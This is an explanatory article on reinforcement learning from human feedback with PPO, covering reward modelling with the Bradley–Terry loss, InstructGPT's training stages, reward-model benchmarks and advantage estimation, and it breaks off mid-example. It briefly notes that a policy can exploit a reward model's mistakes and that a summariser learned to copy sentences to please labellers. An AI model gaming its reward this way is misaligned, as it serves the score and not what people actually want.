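# Reinforcement learning from human feedback with PPO: the single scalar reward, and how pairwise methods compare on several objectives

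## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to behave in ways people prefer, for tasks where nobody can write a formula for good behaviour. People compare samples of the system's output. A second model learns from those comparisons to score any output, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the system so that its outputs score higher. In the best-known early systems, that algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). RLHF became widely known in 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

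### From token probabilities to answers

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, accordingly write the probability of a whole text as a product of token probabilities. For an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens to a prompt $x$, this gives

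$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots\pi(y_n \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{n-1})$$

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France. The model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 as the first token, then a full stop a probability of 0.5, and then the end of the answer a probability of 0.9. The answer "Paris." therefore has probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27. The probability of a long answer is the product of hundreds of such factors and is tiny, so practitioners work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

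Developers first pretrain a model on trillions of tokens from the web, books and code, adjusting its parameters so that it gives a high probability to whichever token came next. The resulting base model is very good at continuing text, but it answers a question only when an answer is a likely continuation. Nathan Lambert's *Lecture 1*, from his course on RLHF, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, given the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training of the kind described below, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

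The mismatch is worse with instructions. According to Fortune (2022), if a user asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might well begin writing similar phrases. That is a reasonable prediction, since such a sentence could easily appear in a list of exercises on the web, but it doesn't help the user. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, call the next-token objective "misaligned" because predicting a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the extra training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, and reports that it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

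### Policy, reward and reference model

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes to receive more of it. A policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. In RLHF, the language model is the policy, the prompt is the situation and the answer is the action, although an algorithm can also treat each token as a separate action.

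In a standard reinforcement learning problem, the designer knows the reward function. Balancing a pole on a cart, for example, gives one point for every time step the pole stays up. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists three ways the method differs from this. A learned model of human preferences replaces the known reward function. The answer to one prompt normally doesn't affect which prompt comes next. And the reward applies to the whole answer, not to each token.

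The learned reward comes from preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a label recording which one someone preferred. Developers could ask for scores out of ten instead, but Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful in synthetic tests.

A reward model is trustworthy only on text that resembles its training data. RLHF therefore keeps the policy close to a reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

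$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

To calculate the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, we take the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's for each possible answer, then average these logarithms, weighting each answer by how often the policy gives it.

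In a simple example, a prompt has only two possible answers, yes and no, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. Early in training, the policy gives yes 0.6 and no 0.4, so the divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02. Later, the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and the same sum is 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37. The probability of yes is now four times as far from its starting point, and the divergence is about eighteen times as large. The divergence is zero only when the two models agree exactly. It is not a true distance, because swapping the two models in the second case gives 0.51 instead of 0.37.

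The KL penalty subtracts a multiple of this quantity from the reward. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues give two purposes for it in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). It encourages the policy to keep exploring instead of collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it stops the policy from producing text too unlike what the reward model saw in training.

### The three stages

Others copied the version of the procedure that Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a family of models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters.

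OpenAI first had a team of about 40 contractors write demonstrations, or examples of good answers, for about 13,000 prompts, some submitted by customers and some written by the contractors. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. Like pretraining, SFT raises the probability of each next token, but the text is now a prompt followed by a person's answer. The fine-tuned model served as both the starting policy for reinforcement learning and the reference model.

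In the second stage, the contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. Every two answers in a ranking form a preference pair, so one ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs. OpenAI used these pairs to train the reward model, a language model whose last layer outputs a single number. The training loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores.

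The third and last stage was reinforcement learning on about 31,000 customer prompts without human labels. The policy generated an answer to a prompt, the reward model scored it, the KL penalty reduced the score, and PPO updated the policy's parameters in limited steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can repeat the second and third stages by collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's answers. OpenAI collected some comparisons this way, but most were between answers from the supervised models.

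Stiennon and colleagues point to weaknesses in imitation as reasons to go past the first stage. The training loss does not distinguish an important error, such as an invented fact, from a trivial one, such as a different synonym. It also pushes the model to reproduce every demonstration, including the poor ones. And a model trained only on human text can go wrong when it has to continue from its own. Comparisons are also easier for people to provide, because they need to recognise the better answer but not write it.

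### Where the method came from

The original motive, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), was to train behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate, such as the movements of a robot with many joints and a very non-human body. The work built on a long line of research on learning from ratings and rankings, most of it in much simpler settings. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots or Atari games and picked the better clip, usually within three to five seconds. The researchers fitted a neural network reward model to these choices while the agent trained on the model's current rewards. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The reinforcement learning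 algorithms were advantage actor-critic and trust region policy optimisation, which are older than PPO; PPO was adopted later. A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), had the agent imitate experts first and then used comparisons to improve on the result, the same order as InstructGPT's stages.

Ziegler and colleagues brought the approach to language models in 2019, using PPO and a KL penalty to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. For continuing a story in a given style, 5,000 human judgements were enough, with people picking the best of four continuations each time. People preferred the trained model's text to that of the model before reinforcement learning 86% of the time. Summarisation took 60,000 judgements and went less well. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which matched the labellers' choices but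 was not quite what the researchers wanted. Some labellers may have used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate.

Stiennon and colleagues put much of their effort into that problem. They trained their labellers closely until they agreed with researchers about 77% of the time, and gathered 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones in 61% of cases. For a model ten times that size with supervised training alone, the figure was 43%.

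Ouyang and colleagues then moved from a single task to the prompts that OpenAI's customers submitted. Open-ended writing was the most common request, followed by question answering, brainstorming and chat. Labellers preferred the results to GPT-3's, and the three-stage recipe became standard for a few years. Developers have since extended it considerably. Lambert describes the leading models of 2026 as products of many rounds of training that include both RLHF and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

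PPO on a learned scalar reward, as in InstructGPT, is the natural baseline against which to compare later methods that work from pairs of answers.

### Comparing models on two objectives

An objective is one quality on which people judge answers, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Objectives can conflict, most obviously when a user asks for something dangerous. InstructGPT's developers did not resolve this problem. They prioritized helpfulness to the user in training, but asked labellers to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

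With two objectives, it is no longer obvious which of several models is best. Here are four imaginary models with scores from 0 to 10.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 8 |
| D | 5 | 5 |

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates D. Nothing dominates A, B or C, because moving from one of them to another improves one objective and worsens the other. These three form the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Adding the two scores together doesn't show which models are dominated. A and D both total 10, but D is a poor choice for everybody, while A is the right one for a user who cares almost only about helpfulness.

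Researchers often compare whole fronts by their hypervolume, the size of the region that a front dominates, down to a fixed reference point. With two objectives, this is an area. If the reference point is (0, 0), A covers a rectangle of 8 × 2 = 16. B adds 6 × 4 = 24, the area up to a helpfulness of 6 between harmlessness levels 2 and 6, and C adds 3 × 2 = 6 above that, so the hypervolume is 46. D adds nothing because its rectangle lies inside B's.

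Two hypervolumes are comparable only if they share a reference point and a scoring scale. Moving the reference point to (2, 2), for example, reduces the hypervolume here to 18, and A no longer contributes to it. A larger hypervolume also doesn't mean a better choice for every user. Measured from the original reference point, a single model that scored 7 on both objectives would have a hypervolume of 49, more than A, B and C together, but a user who wants helpfulness above all would still be better off with A.

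## How do human comparisons become a single score?

The reward model must learn to score answers that nobody has judged, using preference pairs that contain no scores. Training it this way requires a statistical model from the 1950s and a small change to an ordinary language model.

### Why people compare answers

Rating answers individually requires a labeller to apply the scale consistently. A strict labeller may give a 3 to an answer that a lenient one would give a 4, and either may grow stricter over a day's work. Comparing two answers avoids this problem because the labeller judges both equally strictly.

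Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, measured how much ratings varied in HelpSteer2, a dataset in which several people rated each answer from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, ratings of the same answer differed by two points or more in 43% of cases, and 24% of the answers had both low and high ratings. People also disagree when they compare answers. In MultiPref, a dataset in which several people compared the same two answers, some people preferred one answer and some the other in 46% of the pairs. The HelpSteer2 and MultiPref figures measure different things on different data, so they can't settle whether ratings or comparisons are more reliable. Disagreement also depends on the quality being judged. In MultiPref, labels for harmlessness were fully consistent 87% of the time.

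### The Bradley–Terry model and the loss

Let $r(x, y)$ be the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model, which takes its name from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference of their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

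The symbol ≻ means "beats". Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(x,y_1)}$ gives the second form, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This function turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero gives 0.5, and larger differences move the probability towards 0 or 1. The difference in scores is also the natural logarithm of the odds, so a lead of one point means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

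This is a strong assumption about people. If A scores one point higher than B, and B scores one point higher than C, then A must score two points higher than C, and the model predicts that people prefer A to C 88% of the time. The model cannot represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Nobody knows the scores in advance, so developers estimate them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the observed labels as probable as possible. Write $y_w$ for the winner of a pair and $y_l$ for the loser. If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its $N$ labels:

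$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without changing which scores are best. Training algorithms minimise a loss, so the last step is to reverse the sign. The loss on a single pair is then

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

and the reward model's training loss is the average of this quantity over the dataset.

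Suppose the model scores the preferred answer 1.2 and the other answer 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer is σ(1) = 0.73, and the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the labeller had picked the other answer, the predicted probability of that choice would have been 0.27, and the loss would have been 1.31.

| Winner's lead in score | Predicted chance of this label | Loss |
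|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Each training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, by an amount that depends on the gradient of the loss. The size of this gradient equals the probability the model gave to the wrong result, which is 0.27 in the example. If the winner had trailed by one point instead of leading by one, it would have been 0.73, so surprising labels change the model most.

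If a hundred people judged the same pair and 73 chose the first answer, the loss would be lowest when that answer's score led by about one point, since ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. But most datasets record only one label per pair, and the loss on such a pair keeps falling as the lead grows. Only the need to fit the other pairs and the limits developers place on training keep the lead from growing indefinitely. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model after pretraining, describes Bradley–Terry scores as "unbounded and noisy" and warns that a higher score doesn't always mean a better response.

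### The network and its training data

A language model converts the text so far into a long list of numbers, called a hidden vector. Its final layer, the unembedding layer, converts this vector into one value for each token in the vocabulary, and these values determine the next-token probabilities. To build a reward model, Ouyang and colleagues removed this layer from a fine-tuned GPT-3 and had the network output a single number instead. Reward models typically compute this number from the hidden vector at the last token of the answer, where the vector reflects the prompt and the whole answer.

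The reward model scores each answer separately. Only the training loss compares two answers, by subtracting one score from the other. After training, the model can therefore score a single answer on its own, as PPO requires.

OpenAI used reward models with 6 billion parameters, even for training the policy with 175 billion parameters, because this saved a lot of computation and training larger reward models could be unstable.

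InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time because this produced comparisons faster than showing them two. The product above assumes that pairs are independent, but pairs from the same ranking are far from it. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight of the 36 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, each of these answers could contribute to eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, learning the particular answers instead of what made them good.

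The solution was to put all the pairs from one prompt into a single batch element, so they enter the same update. The network scores each of the nine answers once, the program computes all 36 differences from those scores, and the loss is averaged over the 36 pairs. This stopped the overfitting and considerably improved accuracy on unseen comparisons. It also reduced computation, since it takes nine passes through the network instead of 36. Because of the averaging, a ranking of nine answers carries no more weight in the loss than a ranking of four.

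### Scores have no absolute zero

Now add the same constant $c$ to both scores in a pair. The constant cancels:

$$\big(r(x,y_w) + c\big) - \big(r(x,y_l) + c\big) = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same prediction and loss as scores of 1.2 and 0.2, so neither a score of zero nor the sign of a score has any meaning in itself.

The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Both answers in a preference pair respond to the same prompt, so labellers never judge whether a good poem is better than a good explanation of a tax rule. One reward model might score every poem between 4 and 5 and every tax explanation between −2 and −1, while another might reverse the two ranges. If the score differences between answers to the same prompt are equal in both models, the models have the same loss. In practice, a single network scores everything, so its levels for similar prompts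 tend to be similar, but the loss does not require this.

The loss does constrain how far apart the scores lie, because doubling every score would double every difference and change a prediction of 0.73 to 0.88.

Before starting reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues supplied the missing zero by shifting the reward model's output by a constant so that the contractors' demonstrations had a mean score of 0. A positive score then means, roughly, that an answer scores above the average human-written one. But the constant is the same for every prompt, so the poems in the example would still outscore the tax explanations by the same margin.

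In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, Xu, Zuo and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) argue that the standard method is flawed because Bradley–Terry scores are often poorly calibrated across prompts, which can cause errors in a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses the size of each score.

### How well the score predicts people's choices

InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another on 72.6 ± 1.5% of comparisons. A second group, who had produced none of the training data, agreed on 77.3%. On the narrower task of comparing summaries, Stiennon and colleagues had found that even researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

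To test the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues divided the labellers into five groups, trained on the choices of four groups and tested on the fifth, and repeated this with each group as the test group. The models predicted the choices of the labellers they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The small drop suggests that the models had learned mostly shared preferences and not the habits of particular people, although all of these labellers had passed the same screening test.

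No model could have reached 100%, because the labellers contradict one another. If labellers choose independently and, for each pair, every labeller has the same chance of picking the first answer, the highest possible score depends on how much the pairs vary in difficulty. If all pairs were equally hard, agreement of 72.6% would mean that a labeller sides with the majority about 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73), and a perfect model would score about 84%. If some pairs were obvious to everyone and labellers chose at random on the rest, a perfect model would score only 72.6%. InstructGPT's reward model was therefore somewhere between almost perfect and about 11 points below the highest possible score.

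### Reward models on current benchmarks

Researchers now compare reward models on public benchmarks. The first widely used one, RewardBench, dates from 2024 and tests whether a reward model can choose the better of two answers. Stanford AIMS Lab lists *RewardBench* as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models well, but lists the newer *RewardBench 2* as not saturated.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder. Each of its 1,865 prompts normally comes with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts are real user requests that earlier benchmarks had not used. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The best average in the paper was 84.1%, from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that outputs a single score. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a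 general-purpose model prompted to judge answers, reached 79.5%.

| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Several correct answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |

The hardest domain for both models contains instructions that a short program can check, such as answering without the letter u. The domain with several correct answers is unusual because it also tests the size of the score differences. For example, if a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, red and green are both correct. A good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, with a larger gap between right and wrong answers than among the right ones.

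These benchmarks mostly test answers with known faults. Predicting what people like is still difficult. Wang and colleagues compared more than 20 reward models and judges on several benchmarks. On the human-preference part of one, Preference Proxy Evaluations, the best model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, was right 70.6% of the time, and most of the others scored between 57% and 68%. InstructGPT's figure from 2022 was 72.4%, but it used different prompts and closely supervised labellers, so comparing the two doesn't show whether models have improved. Both figures are well below the scores above 90% that models reach on safety. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on conversations in which users had picked a clear winner. A proprietary model predicted the winner in 74% of coding conversations and 88% of mathematical ones, while a public model did so in 57% and 71%. The samples were small,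 with 195 conversations in coding and 120 in mathematics.

Generative reward models, which write an assessment before giving a verdict, are a popular alternative to scalar models, which output a single number. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that their 8-billion-parameter generative model scored 75.7% on RM-Bench, a benchmark that penalises reward models for favouring style over content. None of the scalar models they compared it with exceeded 68.3%. However, the comparison left out the Skywork-Reward-V2 models. Wang and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version, which is a scalar model, scored 82.6% on the same benchmark. The training data and the underlying language model may matter more here than the form of the output.

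### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Benchmark accuracy helps reject poor reward models, but it only weakly predicts which of the decent ones will train the best policy.

Malik and colleagues tested in two ways whether a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts how well it works in use. They used best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. With 16 answers per prompt and 113 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 score and average performance on seven other tests was 0.87. They also used PPO to train the same starting policy, Tülu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to give poor results, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all raised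 the policy's average to about 60.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped. Performance fell sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different lineages. This happened, for example, when a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct was used to train the Tülu policy, even though both descend from the same base model. Performance also dropped when the reward model had been trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a leading reward model to their own model, instead of downloading the leading reward model itself.

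A reward model's accuracy depends only on which answer in a pair scores higher, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gap. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that policy-gradient methods, which include PPO, improve the policy slowly when reward variance is low, however accurate the reward model is. Reward variance measures how widely the scores spread across the answers that the current policy is likely to write. For example, a reward model might score gibberish ten points below sensible text but separate the policy's own answers by only hundredths of a point. Even if it ranks every pair correctly, a policy that never writes gibberish learns almost nothing from it, because the policy's good and bad answers earn nearly the same reward.

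One experiment used an existing reward model in place of true human preferences. Compressing that model's scores without changing any rankings produced a second model with perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11. A third model, trained on the policy's own answers, had an accuracy of 66% on those answers and a variance of 0.63, and it improved the policy much faster than the perfectly accurate model did. Across all the reward models tested, the correlation with true improvement after one pass through the data was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's answers. The negative correlation is due in large part to the deliberately compressed model, and the experiments used simpler algorithms than PPO.

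Accuracy still matters in longer training runs. With an inaccurate reward model, true quality stopped rising sooner and could eventually fall as the policy exploited the model's mistakes. Reward variance also depends on the policy, since the same reward model can give widely different scores to one policy's answers and nearly equal scores to another's. In further tests with public reward models, the best reward model changed with the starting policy, which may partly explain the lineage effect in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs.

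Later work has found the same gap between how well reward models select answers and how well they train policies. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three kinds of reward model performed similarly in best-of-N sampling, but two quickly degraded the policy under PPO. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compares 17 reward models used with group relative policy optimisation, an algorithm related to PPO. Accuracy on a multilingual version of RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in the quality of the trained policies, while accuracy on CARE, a benchmark of cultural awareness, explained more than 60%.

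A benchmark close to the intended use may therefore predict the quality of trained policies better than a general one. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) argues this for personal preferences and reports a higher correlation with the performance of PPO-trained policies than other benchmarks achieve. *R-Align* (2026) scores generative reward models on the reasons they write as well as their verdicts. On one dataset, this score had a correlation of 0.947 with the quality of the trained policies, while the accuracy of the verdicts alone predicted it poorly. Both groups of researchers tested measures they had designed themselves, so the figures need independent confirmation.

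## How does PPO use the score to change the model?

In the last stage of RLHF, PPO uses the reward model's scores to adjust the policy's parameters. The best possible policy has an exact formula, but nobody can compute it for a language model, so PPO moves towards that policy in small steps, using a fresh batch of the current policy's answers each time.

### The objective and its exact solution

The objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model:

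$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The reward term is the average score of the policy's answers to prompts from the training set $D$. The coefficient β sets the penalty for each unit of KL divergence from the reference model. If β is 0.1, one more unit of divergence raises the objective only if it adds more than 0.1 points of reward.

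For a single prompt, we can write both terms as one sum over all possible answers and take out a factor of −β:

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The right-hand side is almost a KL divergence, except that the quantities in the denominator don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, $Z(x)$, turns them into a probability distribution:

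$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective for this prompt then becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore exactly $\pi^*$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this result as an update of beliefs, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

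Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, yes and no. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and yes scores one point higher. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of yes by $e^{1/\beta}$. With β = 1, yes gets a probability of 0.73, which is also the share of people who prefer it according to the Bradley–Terry model. With β = 0.5, the probability is 0.88, and with β = 0.1, the odds of yes are about 22,000 to 1.

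Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt multiplies $Z(x)$ and every term in it by the same factor, so the optimum stays the same. If developers could compute the optimum directly, the arbitrary levels that a reward model gives to poems and tax explanations would do no harm.

They can't, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible 100-token answers, and the reward model would have to score each of them. Comparing two answers is easy, since $Z(x)$ cancels when we divide one probability by the other. But a language model writes one token at a time, and the optimal probability of the first token depends on the scores of all the answers that begin with it.

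The formula also describes only a limit. InstructGPT used β = 0.02, at which a one-point lead in score would multiply an answer's odds by $e^{50}$, or about 5 × 10²¹. A policy trained for a limited time may end up far from that limit, so the result depends on the training algorithm as well as the objective. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) makes the related point that PPO and similar algorithms optimise substitutes that only approximate this objective.

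### From a score to a gradient

PPO belongs to a family of algorithms called policy gradient methods. They estimate which small change to the policy's parameters, $\theta$, would raise the expected reward the most. Let $R(y)$ be the total reward of an answer. Since the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm,

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

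The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own answers, so a program can estimate it from a sample. For each sampled answer, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make that answer more likely, and the reward determines how far to move them. The program needs only the reward's value, not how the reward would change if the wording were slightly different.

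This estimate is very noisy. If all of the answers to a prompt score between 4 and 5, each update raises the probability of whatever the policy wrote, with only slightly more force for the better answers. Subtracting the reward that was expected before the policy acted reduces the noise. This does not change the average gradient, because the probabilities always add up to 1, so the subtracted part averages out to zero. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) explains that the different versions of the estimate have the same expected value but different variances. The result of the subtraction is called the advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than expected. The update makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

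Subtracting the expected score also removes arbitrary differences in score level between prompts, provided that the expectation is accurate. An answer that scores 4.8 where 4.5 is expected has the same advantage as one that scores −1.2 where −1.5 is expected.

### One action or many

An algorithm can treat the whole answer as one action. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT's training this way, as a "bandit environment" that presents a prompt, receives a response, gives a reward and ends the episode. An algorithm that gives the answer a single advantage applies it to every token. If a good explanation contains one invented date and scores below average, the update makes every token in it less likely, including the correct ones. Over many samples, the effect on the correct tokens evens out because they also appear in better answers.

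If each token is an action, the situation is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the algorithm can give every token its own advantage. To do this, it must predict before each token how much reward is still to come. *TPPO* (2026) considers answers that either succeed or fail, with no rewards along the way. With exact predictions, a token's advantage is the change it makes to the probability of success. If that probability falls from 0.8 to 0.3 when the policy writes the invented date, the date has an advantage of −0.5, and the harmless words around it have advantages near zero.

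According to Lambert, many implementations of RLHF treat the whole answer as a single action. PPO as OpenAI used it combines this approach with one that treats each token as an action. The reward model scores only the whole answer, but the KL penalty, the predictions and the policy updates all apply to individual tokens.

### Four networks in memory

PPO needs four networks during training.

| Network | Usual starting point | Output | Changes during PPO? |
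|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | SFT model | Probabilities for the next token | Yes |
| Reference model | SFT model | Probabilities for the next token | No |
| Reward model | Trained on preference pairs | One score for a finished answer | No |
| Value model | Reward model | Predicted reward still to come, at every token | Yes |

The value model, or critic, has the same structure as the reward model, but the program reads its output at every token. In InstructGPT, both had 6 billion parameters. Smaller models also need a lot of memory. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's early summarisation work with open models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. They had eight H100 graphics processors in each machine, but still moved the reference and reward models to ordinary memory when training the largest policy.

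### One training iteration

Each iteration begins with a batch of prompts (512 for InstructGPT). The policy writes an answer to each prompt, and the program stores the probability the policy gave each token it wrote. The reward model then scores each finished answer.

Next, the program combines the score and the KL penalty into one reward per token. For token $t$ of an answer with $T$ tokens,

$$r_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

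where $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before $t$. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the usual arrangement, with the penalty spread over the tokens and the score added at the end. The log-ratios of the tokens add up to the log-ratio of the whole answer, and the average of that over many answers is the KL divergence. For a single token, the log-ratio can be negative. The policy then receives a small bonus for a token to which it gives less probability than the reference model does.

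The answer "Paris." from earlier has three tokens, which are the word, the full stop and the end of the answer. If the reward model scores the answer 1.0, β is 0.1, and the log-ratios are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3, then the penalties are 0.05, −0.02 and 0.03. The rewards are therefore −0.05, 0.02 and 1.0 − 0.03 = 0.97.

Before each token, the value model predicts the reward still to come. Suppose these values are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. After the last token, no reward remains, so the value is 0.

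To turn rewards and values into advantages, PPO uses generalised advantage estimation, a method from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015). For each token, the program calculates how much the outlook improved:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

This is the reward received plus the new prediction, minus the old prediction. The discount factor γ would make later rewards count for less, but with language models it is normally 1. The program then works backwards from the end of the answer, adding to each token's own improvement a share of the next token's advantage:

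$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\hat{A}_{t+1}$$

With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, the example gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\delta_3 &= 0.97 + 0 - 0.8 = 0.17, & \hat{A}_3 &= 0.17\\
\delta_2 &= 0.02 + 0.8 - 0.7 = 0.12, & \hat{A}_2 &= 0.12 + 0.95 \times 0.17 \approx 0.282\\
\delta_1 &= -0.05 + 0.7 - 0.6 = 0.05, & \hat{A}_1 &= 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2815 \approx 0.317
\end{aligned}$$

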